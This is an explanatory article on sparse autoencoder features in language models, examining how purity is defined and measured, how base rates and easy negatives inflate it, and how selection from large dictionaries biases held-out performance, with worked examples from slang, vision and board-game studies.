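# Does high purity predict the held-out performance of sparse autoencoder features in language models?

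## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what counts as held-out data?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of many thousands. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. Some features respond to easily recognisable things, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or bugs in computer code. Researchers use features to study what a model represents, flag toxic text, and change a model's output by adding a feature's direction to the model's activity (steering).

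People often pick a feature from the dictionary for its high purity, which means that nearly all the examples on which it fires belong to the wanted concept. The question here is whether a feature that looked pure on the examples used to pick it will also work on examples that were not. A feature works if it fires where the concept is present and stays silent where it is absent. A very pure feature can still fail to fire on many examples of its concept.

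### From tokens to features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an SAE starts from the activation vector, the list of numbers that each token has at each layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 numbers. A token's vector also carries information about the text before it, so the same word can have quite different vectors in two sentences.

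Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a tiny language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and gives each concept a direction across many neurons. If this is right, and only a few concepts are active at any moment, a second network might recover the directions.

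An SAE attempts this in two steps. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation vector of one token. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the encoder turns $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list of feature activations, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

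$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

Each feature has one row of $\mathbf{W}_{enc}$, which determines when it fires, and one column of $\mathbf{W}_{dec}$, which is its direction. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ to zero. The oldest version, ReLU, zeroes only the negative values. JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and zeroes the rest, so a feature can be zero just because other features had larger activations.

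Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. $S$ is the sum of the activations in the early SAEs and the number of non-zero activations in *Gemma Scope*. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. Neither part refers to human concepts, so the loss does not reward an SAE for having one clean "toxicity" feature rather than spreading toxicity over forty features.

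SAEs have grown much larger. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reached 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time, although about 65 percent of them never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. Public SAEs are usually smaller, commonly with 16,000 to 131,000 features per layer. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, offers 32,000 to 128,000. Google's newer suite, documented in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), goes up to 256,000 on every layer and a million on a few.

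A dictionary's size determines how many candidate features someone can search. The *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries for Qwen3-8B have 65,536 features on each of 36 layers, so someone who searches all of them for a toxicity feature is choosing among about 2.4 million (65,536 × 36).

### How a feature gets its meaning

A newly trained feature is only a number in a list, and people assign its meaning afterwards. The most direct way to do this is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and read them. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their features with passages from the top 20. But reading only the strongest examples makes a label seem to fit better than it does. When the same researchers had a language model grade about 1,000 activations of each of four features, weaker activations matched the label less well. Their Golden Gate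 Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

Language models now write most feature labels because nobody can read passages for a million features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses a procedure in which one model reads samples that activate a feature, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will fire on other samples. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A label can read well and still fail to predict the feature's activations. For the first five features of one dictionary, the scores ran from −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object") to 0.57 (the number 5, plus some names and nouns).

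The same work includes an early example of a feature that is easy to label but covers only some of what its label describes. The feature's stronger activations were almost entirely on apostrophes, but it did not activate on many other apostrophes. Other features activated on the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't".

A researcher who already has a concept in mind will more often start from prompts. Templeton and colleagues would run a single prompt, see which features fired most strongly on the key word, and then keep only those that were active on every prompt in a positive set and inactive on a negative set. One feature they found fired on a misspelt variable name in a Python program, which could have meant that it represented Python, typos, or errors. In further tests, it also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme and on code that divided by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English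 prose. They needed these further examples to settle on the label "errors in code."

With larger labelled sets, researchers search by ranking the features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) keeps the features whose average activation differs most between the two classes of training prompts. *Qwen-Scope* ranks features by the difference between how often they fire on toxic texts and on clean ones. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) chooses the best one or five features for each of 113 tasks on that task's training data, then reports the test accuracy they achieve.

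A feature has a separate activation on every token, so each of these methods needs a rule for when it fires on a whole text. *Qwen-Scope* counts a feature as firing on a text if its activation exceeds zero on any token. Kantamneni and colleagues use only the last token. The same feature can fire on many texts under the any-token rule and on almost none under the last-token rule. Under the any-token rule, it also has more chances to fire on longer texts.

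### Four bodies of data

"Training data" is an ambiguous phrase in this field, because four separate bodies of text lie behind any claim about a feature.

The model's training text is the text it learned from. Bricken and colleagues trained their language model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection.

Researchers train an SAE after the language model is finished. They run text through the model, record the activation vectors, and fit the SAE to those vectors. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of them. The text doesn't have to come from the model's own training data. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs for the Gemma 2 models on text of the kind used to train Gemma 1, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a public set of educational web pages for Qwen3 models. Templeton and colleagues included no images or chat-formatted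 conversations in their SAE's training data, yet the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on pictures of the bridge. This is evidence in favour of SAE features, because pictures are very different from the text the SAE was trained on.

The selection set holds the examples used to find, choose or label a feature, or to set its threshold. The held-out set comes from the same source but played no part in any of those decisions. For its toxicity experiment, *Qwen-Scope* took roughly 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean ones to rank the features, and kept 500 of each for evaluation. The detector uses the top one, two, five or ten features at a layer and labels a text toxic if any of them fires anywhere in it. On held-out English text, the best F1, a score between 0 and 1 explained below, was above 0.90 for both models tested.

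A shifted set is also held-out data, but it comes from a different source, domain, language or format. *Qwen-Scope* applied the English features to other languages, and the detector still performed well in Russian and French but much worse in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. A claim that a feature "generalises" should therefore specify what kind of new data the feature was tested on.

Prompts that an SAE never trained on can still give a biased estimate of a feature's performance if the researcher used them to choose that feature. The prompts don't change the SAE's weights, but they affect which of its 65,536 features the researcher selects, so the selection is itself fitted to the data. Suppose there are five toxic prompts and five clean ones, and each feature has an independent 50% chance of firing on each prompt. The probability that a given feature fires on all the toxic prompts and none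 of the clean ones is one in 1,024, so about 64 of the 65,536 features would separate the prompts perfectly by luck. Real features don't fire at random, and luck matters far less with 4,000 examples than with ten. But a large selection set can still have quirks, such as toxic texts that all come from one forum, and ranking features on that set will favor any that respond to those quirks.

A held-out text may well have appeared in the training data of the language model or the SAE. It still counts as held-out here as long as nobody used it to choose the feature. Neither kind of training gave the SAE toxicity labels.

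Information from held-out data can leak into a result in subtle ways. The team used held-out scores to pick the best layer, so the F1 above 0.90 reported for that layer is somewhat inflated. The inflation is probably small, because when the team instead chose the layer with the largest firing gap in the selection set, it was usually the best layer or close to it. Kantamneni and colleagues are stricter. They choose among methods on validation data and use the test set only at the end, because picking the best of many SAEs by test score could make SAEs appear to beat simpler methods when they do not.

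### Counting hits and misses

Once each text is marked by whether the feature fires on it, four counts describe the feature's performance. For example, a feature might be tested on 100 texts that contain the concept (positives) and 100 that do not (negatives).

| | Feature fires | Feature stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 60 true positives | 40 false negatives | 100 |
| Concept absent | 2 false positives | 98 true negatives | 100 |

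Precision is the share of firings that are correct, here 60 of 62, or 97 percent. For a yes-or-no concept, precision is the same as purity. Recall is the share of positives on which the feature fires, here 60 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives on which it fires, here 2 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two, here 0.74.

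AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses activation strength and needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If the example feature only gave a yes or no, its AUROC would be 0.79. Activation strengths could barely change that figure, because the 40 positives the feature missed and the 98 negatives on which it was inactive all score zero. Even the top features from a search commonly score well below 0.79. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), the 100 features with the highest AUROC for telling reasoning text from other text averaged 0.667.

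The measures can disagree about which feature is better. Suppose a second feature fires on 95 of the positives and 37 of the negatives. Its firing gap is 58 percentage points and its yes-or-no AUROC is 0.79, both the same as the first feature's. Its purity is much lower, at 72 percent, but its F1 is higher, at 0.82. Ranking by purity therefore selects the first feature, which misses 40 of the 100 positives, while ranking by F1 selects the second, with its 37 false alarms.

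## What does purity measure, and what does it leave out?

Purity in its simplest form doesn't count examples of the concept on which the feature doesn't fire, so a feature can miss nine in ten of those examples and still have a purity of 100 percent. Purity also depends on how common the concept is in the test examples. If half of them contain the concept, a feature that fires at random will have a purity of about 50 percent. If only one in a thousand does, even a feature that rarely fires on examples without the concept can be wrong most of the times it fires.

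Researchers also use the word, or a near-synonym, for calculations that count different things:

| Measure | Counted over | Firings that enter the score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | tokens or texts | all, equally |
| Binary class purity | images | all, equally |
| Weighted class purity | images | all, in proportion to their strength |
| Specificity ratings | tokens in context | a sample of about 1,000 non-zero activations |
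| Lexical purity | tokens | the 20 strongest |
| FADE purity | texts, each scored by its strongest token | a sample of strong and weak activations, at every threshold |

### The definitions in use

Image datasets come with labels, which makes purity easy to define on them. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, trained SAEs on the output of vision models, which produce one activation vector per image. They measured purity on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Write $A_j$ for the set of images on which feature $j$ fires, $y^{(i)}$ for the class of image $i$, and $z_j^{(i)}$ for the feature's activation on that image. The feature's dominant class $c_j^\star$ is the class with the most images in $A_j$. Binary purity is that class's share of the firings:

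$$\text{Purity}_j^{\text{bin}} = \frac{|\{i \in A_j : y^{(i)} = c_j^\star\}|}{|A_j|}$$

Weighted purity counts each image in proportion to how strongly the feature fires on it:

$$\text{Purity}_j^{\text{wgt}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A_j,\; y^{(i)} = c_j^\star} z_j^{(i)}}{\sum_{i \in A_j} z_j^{(i)}}$$

Suppose a feature fires at strength 10 on two images of goldfinches and at strength 1 on five images from five other classes. Its binary purity is 29 percent (2 of 7 images), and its weighted purity is 80 percent (20 of 25 units of activation).

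Neither score requires anyone to name a concept, but this has drawbacks. The same images determine both the dominant class and the score, so a feature that fires on a single image gets a perfect 1. Purity is also low when a feature represents something broader than the labels. ImageNet divides dogs into more than a hundred breeds, so a feature that fires on all dogs and nothing else would score about 0.01.

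Class size also limits purity. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of each class, 50,000 in all. In the SAEs where 32 of the 8,192 features fire on each image, the average feature fires on about 195 images (50,000 × 32 / 8,192). At most 50 of those can share a class, so the feature's purity can't exceed 26 percent. With 128 features firing per image, the limit is 6 percent. For one of the three vision models, Jacquier and colleagues report average binary purities of 24 and 6.5 percent in these two settings. Features that fire less often than average can exceed these limits, but purities this low are weak evidence that the features are muddled.

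Binary purity for a yes-or-no concept named in advance is the same as precision. Text seldom comes with labels for abstract concepts, so Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade what they called specificity, meaning that the concept is reliably present in the context when the feature is active. The grader was Claude 3 Opus, a larger relative of the model under study. It graded only activations above zero, all taken from the SAE's own training data.

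A sample that contains only text on which a feature fired can't show where the feature should have fired but didn't. The researchers acknowledged that it was harder to quantify sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature fires on text that matches its label. In one basic check, their Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages.

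Other definitions use only the strongest firings. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, were looking for features that respond to a single word. Their lexical purity takes the 20 tokens that activate a feature most and finds the share that are the same word, ignoring capital letters:

$$\text{purity} = \max_t \frac{|\{i \in [k] : t_i = t\}|}{k}, \qquad k = 20$$

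Their threshold was 0.6, so at least 12 of the 20 had to match. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an equivalent measure for images, the share of a feature's $k$ most activating patches that carry the same label.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give the name to a score that does respond to missed cases. FADE tests how well a written description fits a feature. It scores each sentence in a large collection by the feature's strongest activation on any token, then draws 500 sentences, 50 from the very top and 450 spread over lower ranges. A language model rates each one 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the description, and FADE discards the ambiguous 1s. As the firing threshold comes down from the strongest activation to the weakest, each step $j$ has a recall $r_j$ and a precision $p_j$. FADE's purity is the average precision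 over those steps:

$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

Average precision weights each step's precision by the recall that step adds. The earlier example feature, with 97 percent purity, fires on 60 of 100 positives and 2 of 100 negatives. If the two false alarms are its weakest firings, the 60 positives are added at a precision of 1. The 40 missed positives are added only at the last step, where the threshold admits every example and precision is 0.5. The average precision is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. So a FADE purity of 0.80 and a precision of 0.97 can describe the same feature on the same data.

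FADE reports three other scores besides purity. Responsiveness uses the same rated sentences as purity and measures how well the activations separate the two groups, calculated as $|2 \cdot \text{AUROC} - 1|$, ignoring ties. Clarity uses the same calculation to compare sentences that a language model writes from the description with ordinary sentences from the collection. Faithfulness measures the feature's effect on the model's output. FADE scales the feature's activation up and down while the model continues a text, and computes $(\max R - R_0)/(1 - R_0)$, where $R$ is the share of continuations that express the concept at each setting and $R_0$ is the share with the feature at zero. Purity does not measure this effect, so a pure feature can still have no useful effect when used for steering.

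### Purity and the base rate

Suppose a test set has $N$ examples, of which a share $b$, the base rate, belong to the concept. There are $bN$ positives, and a feature with recall $r$ fires on $brN$ of them. There are $(1-b)N$ negatives, and a feature with false-positive rate $f$ fires on $(1-b)fN$ of those. Purity is the correct firings divided by all firings, and $N$ cancels:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

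It helps to rewrite this as the number of correct firings for each false one:

$$\frac{\text{purity}}{1-\text{purity}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

Purity depends on the feature only through $r/f$, the ratio of its recall to its false-alarm rate. A feature that fires on 90 percent of positives and 9 percent of negatives therefore has the same purity, on any mix of examples, as one that fires on 1 percent of positives and 0.1 percent of negatives. On a balanced set, both score 91 percent, although the first detects ninety times as many positives. A feature with no false alarms has a purity of 1, however few positives it detects.

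The other factor, $b/(1-b)$, depends only on the dataset. Moving from a balanced set to one with 1 percent positives divides the number of correct firings per false alarm by 99, even if the feature does not change its firing rate on either positives or negatives. F1 also changes, because it includes precision. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, therefore reports F1 twice, once with half the examples positive and once with 3,600 extra negatives, which lowers the share of positives to about 1 percent.

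### A slang feature with 96.6 percent purity

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, looked for slang features in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open chat model from Google. They built their dataset from words with both a slang and a literal sense, such as "fire" in "that movie was straight fire" and in "a big fire in London". The dataset covers English, Hebrew and Russian, with 5,256 slang tokens and 7,697 literal ones. The researchers treated each of the 131,072 features in a dictionary as a slang detector, classifying a token as slang whenever the feature fired.

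One feature they single out, number 93521 at layer 20, has a precision of 0.966, a recall of 0.240 and an F1 of 0.384. When it fires, the token is nearly always slang, but it does not fire on about three-quarters of slang tokens.

These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.58 percent. A recall of 0.240 on 5,256 slang tokens means about 1,261 correct firings. If those are 96.6 percent of all firings, the total is about 1,306, which leaves about 44 false alarms among the 7,697 literal tokens. This estimate fits the study's figures for each language, in which the feature fires on 1.0 percent of literal tokens in English, 0.3 percent in Hebrew and 1.0 percent in Russian.

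Slang makes up 41 percent of the tokens in this dataset, far more than in most text. The next table shows the formula's results for other base rates, with recall fixed at 24 percent and the false-positive rate at 0.58 percent. It lists firings per 100,000 tokens.

| Share of tokens that are slang | Correct firings | False alarms | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12,000 | 288 | 98% |
| 41% (the dataset) | 9,744 | 343 | 97% |
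| 10% | 2,400 | 519 | 82% |
| 1% | 240 | 571 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 24 | 576 | 4% |

Once slang makes up less than 10 percent of the tokens, the number of false alarms hardly changes as slang becomes rarer, because nearly all the tokens are already negatives. The number of correct firings keeps falling, since there are fewer slang tokens to fire on.

The last rows are a projection and could be too pessimistic, because the negatives in this study are all literal uses of words that can also be slang. Most tokens in an ordinary document are of other kinds, such as commas and articles, and nobody has measured how often the feature fires on those. To keep its purity at 90 percent when 1 percent of tokens are slang, the feature would need a false-positive rate of about 0.027 percent, or one in 3,700 negatives. At that rate it would produce about two false positives in all 7,697 literal tokens, so even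 a dataset this large is barely enough to distinguish a good enough feature from one with a rate several times higher.

The pooled scores are also not held out, because Kialy and colleagues used the same tokens to find the slang features and to grade them. Some of the 0.966 could therefore come from selection. Luck alone probably doesn't explain this feature, though, since it is one of ten at its layer that ranked among the 100 most slang-associated features in each of the three languages separately. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the three lists shared fewer than one feature on average and never more than seven. Steering with the ten features together also made the model's writing less formal, including in six languages not used to find them. The feature seems to carry information about slang, but it would still be a poor slang detector wherever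 slang is rare and the false-positive rate stays near 0.58 percent.

Recall and the false-positive rate also change with the mix of examples, because they are averages. Feature 93521 fires on 40.7 percent of slang tokens in English and 43.0 percent in Russian, but only 13.4 percent in Hebrew. Its pooled recall is only 24 percent because most of the slang tokens are Hebrew. Weighting the languages equally would raise it to 32 percent.

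Other features have the opposite profile. Feature 26379, at the same layer, fires on more than 85 percent of the slang tokens but with much lower precision, so a search by purity would miss it. Training choices can also shift the balance between precision and recall across the whole dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial activations with known underlying features, found that recall rises and precision falls as an SAE lets more features fire at once. A sparser SAE's features may therefore be purer only because they fire on fewer tokens.

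### Easy negatives

The false-positive rate depends on which negatives are in the test. Suppose a "Portuguese" feature fires on 90 of 100 Portuguese texts, 30 of 100 Spanish texts and no English ones. If all the negatives are English, its purity is 100 percent. With 100 Spanish texts instead, it is 75 percent (90 of 120). With 50 of each, it is 86 percent (90 of 105). The feature and the 50 percent base rate are the same in all three tests, so the differences in purity come entirely from the choice of negatives.

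Much of this work uses easy negatives by default because they take no effort to collect. A researcher looking for a toxicity feature can take toxic posts from a forum and clean paragraphs from an encyclopedia, but then any feature that responds to forum writing will look pure. The slang dataset guards against one version of this problem by using the same words in its slang and literal examples, so a feature that merely recognises the word "fire" would also activate on the literal uses. Many more features would have looked like pure slang features if the negatives had been formal documents.

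FADE instead finds difficult negatives by drawing a tenth of its sentences from those on which the feature fires most strongly. This collects the feature's worst mistakes without anyone having to guess what they might be, but it also collects far more positives than a random sample would. When GPT-4o rated sentences for a set of SAE features, 19,716 clearly expressed the description and 243,233 did not express it at all. Excluding ambiguous ratings, about 7.5 percent were positive, although the method assumes that any given concept is rare in natural text. The extra mistakes lower purity and the extra positives raise it, so we can't convert a FADE purity of 0.7 into a rate of correct firings on ordinary text.

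### Strong and weak firings

A feature might fire 5,000 times in a body of text. If its 20 strongest firings are all on one word, its lexical purity is 1.0, regardless of which words the other 4,980 are on.

Weaker firings are usually less pure. In the vision SAEs, weighted purity exceeded binary purity in every setting, sometimes by a wide margin. With 64 features firing per image, the baseline SAE for one vision model had a binary purity of 0.127 and a weighted purity of 0.312. Templeton and colleagues saw purity fall at weaker firings in their language-model features too, and offered several possible explanations. The strength of a firing might represent the model's confidence that the concept is present. The feature might fire weakly on related ideas. The SAE might separate features imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strengths.

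They were not very worried about this, since the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. That is a fair argument for studying or steering the model, but it works less well for detection. Under the any-token rule of the *Qwen-Scope* toxicity detector, one weak stray firing in a long document counts as much as a strong one, so purity over the top 20 tokens would be the wrong measure for a detector like that.

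Raising the threshold increases purity when the weak firings are the impure ones, but it also turns some correct firings into misses. A purity figure therefore applies only at the threshold used to measure it. Better training may reduce the need for this tradeoff. Jacquier and colleagues added a penalty on activations that fall just short of being among the largest on an image. For the vision model with the biggest gains, this raised average binary purity from 0.244 to 0.384 with 32 features firing per image. In the examples they inspected, the ten images that activated a feature most weakly also kept to the same subject, whereas those from the ordinary SAE included other subjects.

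Labels are skewed toward strong firings in the same way. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) compared written labels with where the features fired and found that precision tended to be higher than recall. The labels came from the top activations, which were often in only one or a few languages, so they didn't cover the weaker firings elsewhere.

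### SAE features compared with neurons

None of this means that SAE features are impure by the standards of the alternatives. Puri and colleagues applied FADE to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and 1,000 randomly chosen SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with labels that the same procedure wrote for both. The averages were:

| | Purity | Responsiveness | Clarity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
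| Neurons | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| SAE features | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.16 |

The SAE features were purer than the neurons and separated the rated sentences somewhat better. This agrees with the earlier specificity ratings, in which randomly selected SAE features also beat neurons. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) found a gap in the same direction with a different test. One language model named features from clinical-trial documents, and a second used only the name to pick out the held-out passages on which the feature fires. Replacing the SAE features with neurons or a random dictionary roughly halved the share that could pass. Even so, only 1,772 of 11,082 named SAE features (16 percent) passed. The test used a correlation that accounts for missed passages as well as false alarms, which makes it much more demanding than purity alone.

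The large gap in faithfulness is harder to interpret because the SAE features may have received a much stronger intervention. For neurons, the researchers multiplied the existing activation, while for SAE features they multiplied the highest activation in the dataset.

Clarity showed the opposite result because some SAE features had labels that were nearly right but too broad to produce text that would activate them. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Sentences about belts in general don't activate it, so its clarity is low. Its purity is high because the sentences that do activate it all mention a belt of some kind. A feature with too broad a label can therefore have high purity even if it misses most of what the label describes.

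FADE's purity therefore scores a feature and its label together, and the label can matter more than the feature. Average purity for the SAE features was 0.35 when Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, wrote the labels, and 0.73 when GPT-4o wrote them. That difference is more than four times the gap between neurons and SAE features. A low purity may mean only that a clean feature has a poor label.

### What a false alarm shows

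Purity is more useful for rejecting features than for accepting them. Searching a large dictionary for the purest feature tends to turn up one that scored well on the selection set partly by chance, so its false positives there are more likely to be undercounted than overcounted. If a feature fires on 10 of 100 clean texts, its false-positive rate on texts from that source is probably between 5 and 18 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). More data of the same kind will not eliminate the problem.

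A clean record on a small sample is weak evidence of high purity. A feature that fires on none of 100 clean texts could still have a false-positive rate of 3 percent. At a base rate of 1 percent, its purity would then be only 25 percent, even if it never missed a positive. A feature that has fired ten times and been right every time could have a true purity as low as 74 percent, or lower still if it was picked out from many features. For this reason, Kialy and colleagues graded only features that had fired at least ten times and on at least 5 percent of the slang tokens. At layer 20, 169 of the 131,072 features qualified.

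Some apparent false alarms are mistakes in the labels. GPT-4o-mini labelled part of the slang dataset, and when the researchers checked 100 of its Hebrew labels by hand, they found it had labelled one of the 50 slang uses as literal. If 1 percent of all the tokens labelled literal were really slang, that would be 77 tokens, and a feature with 24 percent recall would fire on about 18 of them. Feature 93521 has only about 44 false alarms, so label errors could account for two-fifths of them. Reading those 44 cases would show how many are real false alarms.

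## What happens when features picked for their purity meet new examples?

A feature's purity usually falls on new examples, because features reach the top of a ranking partly through luck, which doesn't carry over. How far it falls depends mostly on how often the feature fired on the selection set and how many other features were in the search. A feature that was right all 10 times it fired and was picked from 131,072 candidates may have no connection with the concept, while one that was right all 1,000 times will probably do nearly as well on more text from the same source.

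### The best of many noisy scores

A feature's purity score depends on how often the feature is right in general and on which examples happened to be in the set. The chance effects of those examples roughly cancel out across a whole dictionary, but not among the top-ranked features, because a feature is more likely to rank highly if chance raised its score. These effects differ on new examples, so the top scores fall on average even though the features haven't changed.

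Suppose half the examples in a large selection set contain the concept, and a feature is unrelated to it. Each time the feature fires, there is a 50 percent chance that the example contains the concept, so the chance that all ten of ten firings do is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. The slang study's dictionary has 131,072 features. If all the features in a dictionary that size were unrelated to the concept and each fired on exactly ten examples, about 128 of them (131,072 / 1,024) would have a purity of 100 percent. On new examples, their purity would be about 50 percent.

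A real dictionary also contains useful features. Suppose it has 100 more features that each have a true purity of 95 percent and fire ten times. Each has a 60 percent chance of a perfect record ($0.95^{10}$), so about 60 of them would tie with the 128 lucky features at the top. On new examples, the average purity of these 188 features would be about 64 percent.

The problem is worse for features that rarely fire. An unrelated feature that fires three times has a 1 in 8 chance of a perfect record, and one that fires once has a 1 in 2 chance. The top of an unfiltered purity ranking therefore tends to fill with features that rarely fire.

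The figure of 1 in 1,024 is correct only if the ten firings are independent, and often they aren't. If the ten examples are sentences from just two documents, and each document's sentences share a label, the chance of a perfect record rises to 1 in 4. In a dictionary where every feature fired like that, about 33,000 unrelated features would look perfect.

When different features are correlated, the expected number of lucky features is still 128, but they come in clusters. Suppose features came in groups of 100 that always fired together. There would be about 1,311 groups, and 28 percent of the time none would have a perfect record. The rest of the time, a researcher would find at least 100 perfect features. The features in a group might seem to confirm each other, but their scores would all come from the same ten examples.

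### How many firings are enough?

The simplest protection is to ignore features that have fired only a few times. One way to set the minimum is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false discovery by the number of features searched. For a 5 percent risk across 131,072 features, each feature's chance of a perfect record by luck has to be below about 1 in 2.6 million. On a balanced set, the chance is 1 in 2.1 million for 21 firings, which is slightly too high, and 1 in 4.2 million for 22, so the minimum is 22 firings, all correct.

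Fewer pure firings are enough when the concept is rare, because an unrelated feature is then less likely to fire on positive examples. If 1 percent of examples are positive, four pure firings pass the same test. The correction is still valid when features are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary. It doesn't help when a feature's firings all come from a couple of documents.

Passing this test shows only that the feature has some connection with the concept, and its true purity could still be well below 100 percent. The next table gives the lowest true purity compatible with a perfect record, at 95 percent confidence. The last column applies the Bonferroni correction so the limit holds for every feature in the search at once.

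| Firings, all correct | Unrelated features expected to match this | Lower limit, feature named in advance | Lower limit, winner of a search through 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 128 | 74% | 23% |
| 22 | 0.03 | 87% | 51% |
| 60 | practically none | 95% | 78% |
| 300 | practically none | 99% | 95% |

These limits are one-sided. Most software gives a two-sided 95 percent interval, which has a lower limit of about 69 percent for 10 out of 10.

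Requiring a perfect record also excludes good features. A feature with a true purity of 95 percent has only a 32 percent chance of firing 22 times without an error. A rule based on the lower limit would accept a feature with a few errors if it has fired often enough. In the slang study, Kialy and colleagues set a minimum of 5 percent of the slang tokens, or 263 correct firings.

Small samples affect other scores too. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) includes a simulation with 10,000 points drawn from two overlapping bell curves, one for positives and one for negatives. A version of F1 adjusted to a fixed base rate still varied widely between draws when few of the points were positive.

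The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false discovery, which is a strict standard when a researcher wants a list of features rather than a single one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false discoveries on the list. *VFUSE* (2026) applies it to 12,288 features from protein-design models, with a limit of 5 percent.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, accounts for correlations between features with a method called knockoffs. It creates a fake copy of each feature that preserves these correlations but has no connection with the labels. A regression predicts the labels from the real and fake features together, and a real feature passes only if its weight exceeds its copy's by a large enough margin. Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features of a dictionary for Pythia-70M, a very small language model,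 using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Of these features, 129 passed with a 10 percent limit on false discoveries.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 percent are noise or spurious correlations. That seems too strong, because a feature can also fail when it carries real information that other features already supply. The result also doesn't show how the 129 perform on new data, since the paper measures its 77.4 percent accuracy on the same sentences used to fit the classifier. The top feature also fires on 74 percent of the sentences. If half the sentences are positive, its purity for positive sentiment can't exceed about 67 percent, so a search for purity would have rejected the feature that was most useful by this test.

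The most direct protection is to score the selected features on a fresh sample. Suppose each of the 188 perfect features in the illustration fires ten more times on new examples. About 36 of the 60 good features would have a second perfect record, and there is a nearly 90% chance that none of the 128 lucky ones would. The new scores are also free of selection bias, as long as nobody uses them to choose features again.

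### Chess and Othello

Board games offer far more labelled data than most concepts do, because a program can work out where every piece stands from the moves. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used such labels to choose features with high precision on one set of games and then test them on another. They took two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million random Othello games. The concepts were facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3".

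For each fact, the researchers listed every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 across 1,000 games. In 1,000 other games, they predicted that a fact was true whenever any feature on its list fired. The F1 scores below measure how well the predicted boards match the real ones, and the table also includes two baselines and the average score of the best single feature for each fact.

| | Chess | Othello |
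|---|---|---|
| High-precision features combined | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Best single feature for each fact | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| High-precision features combined, model with random weights | 0.01 | 0.08 |

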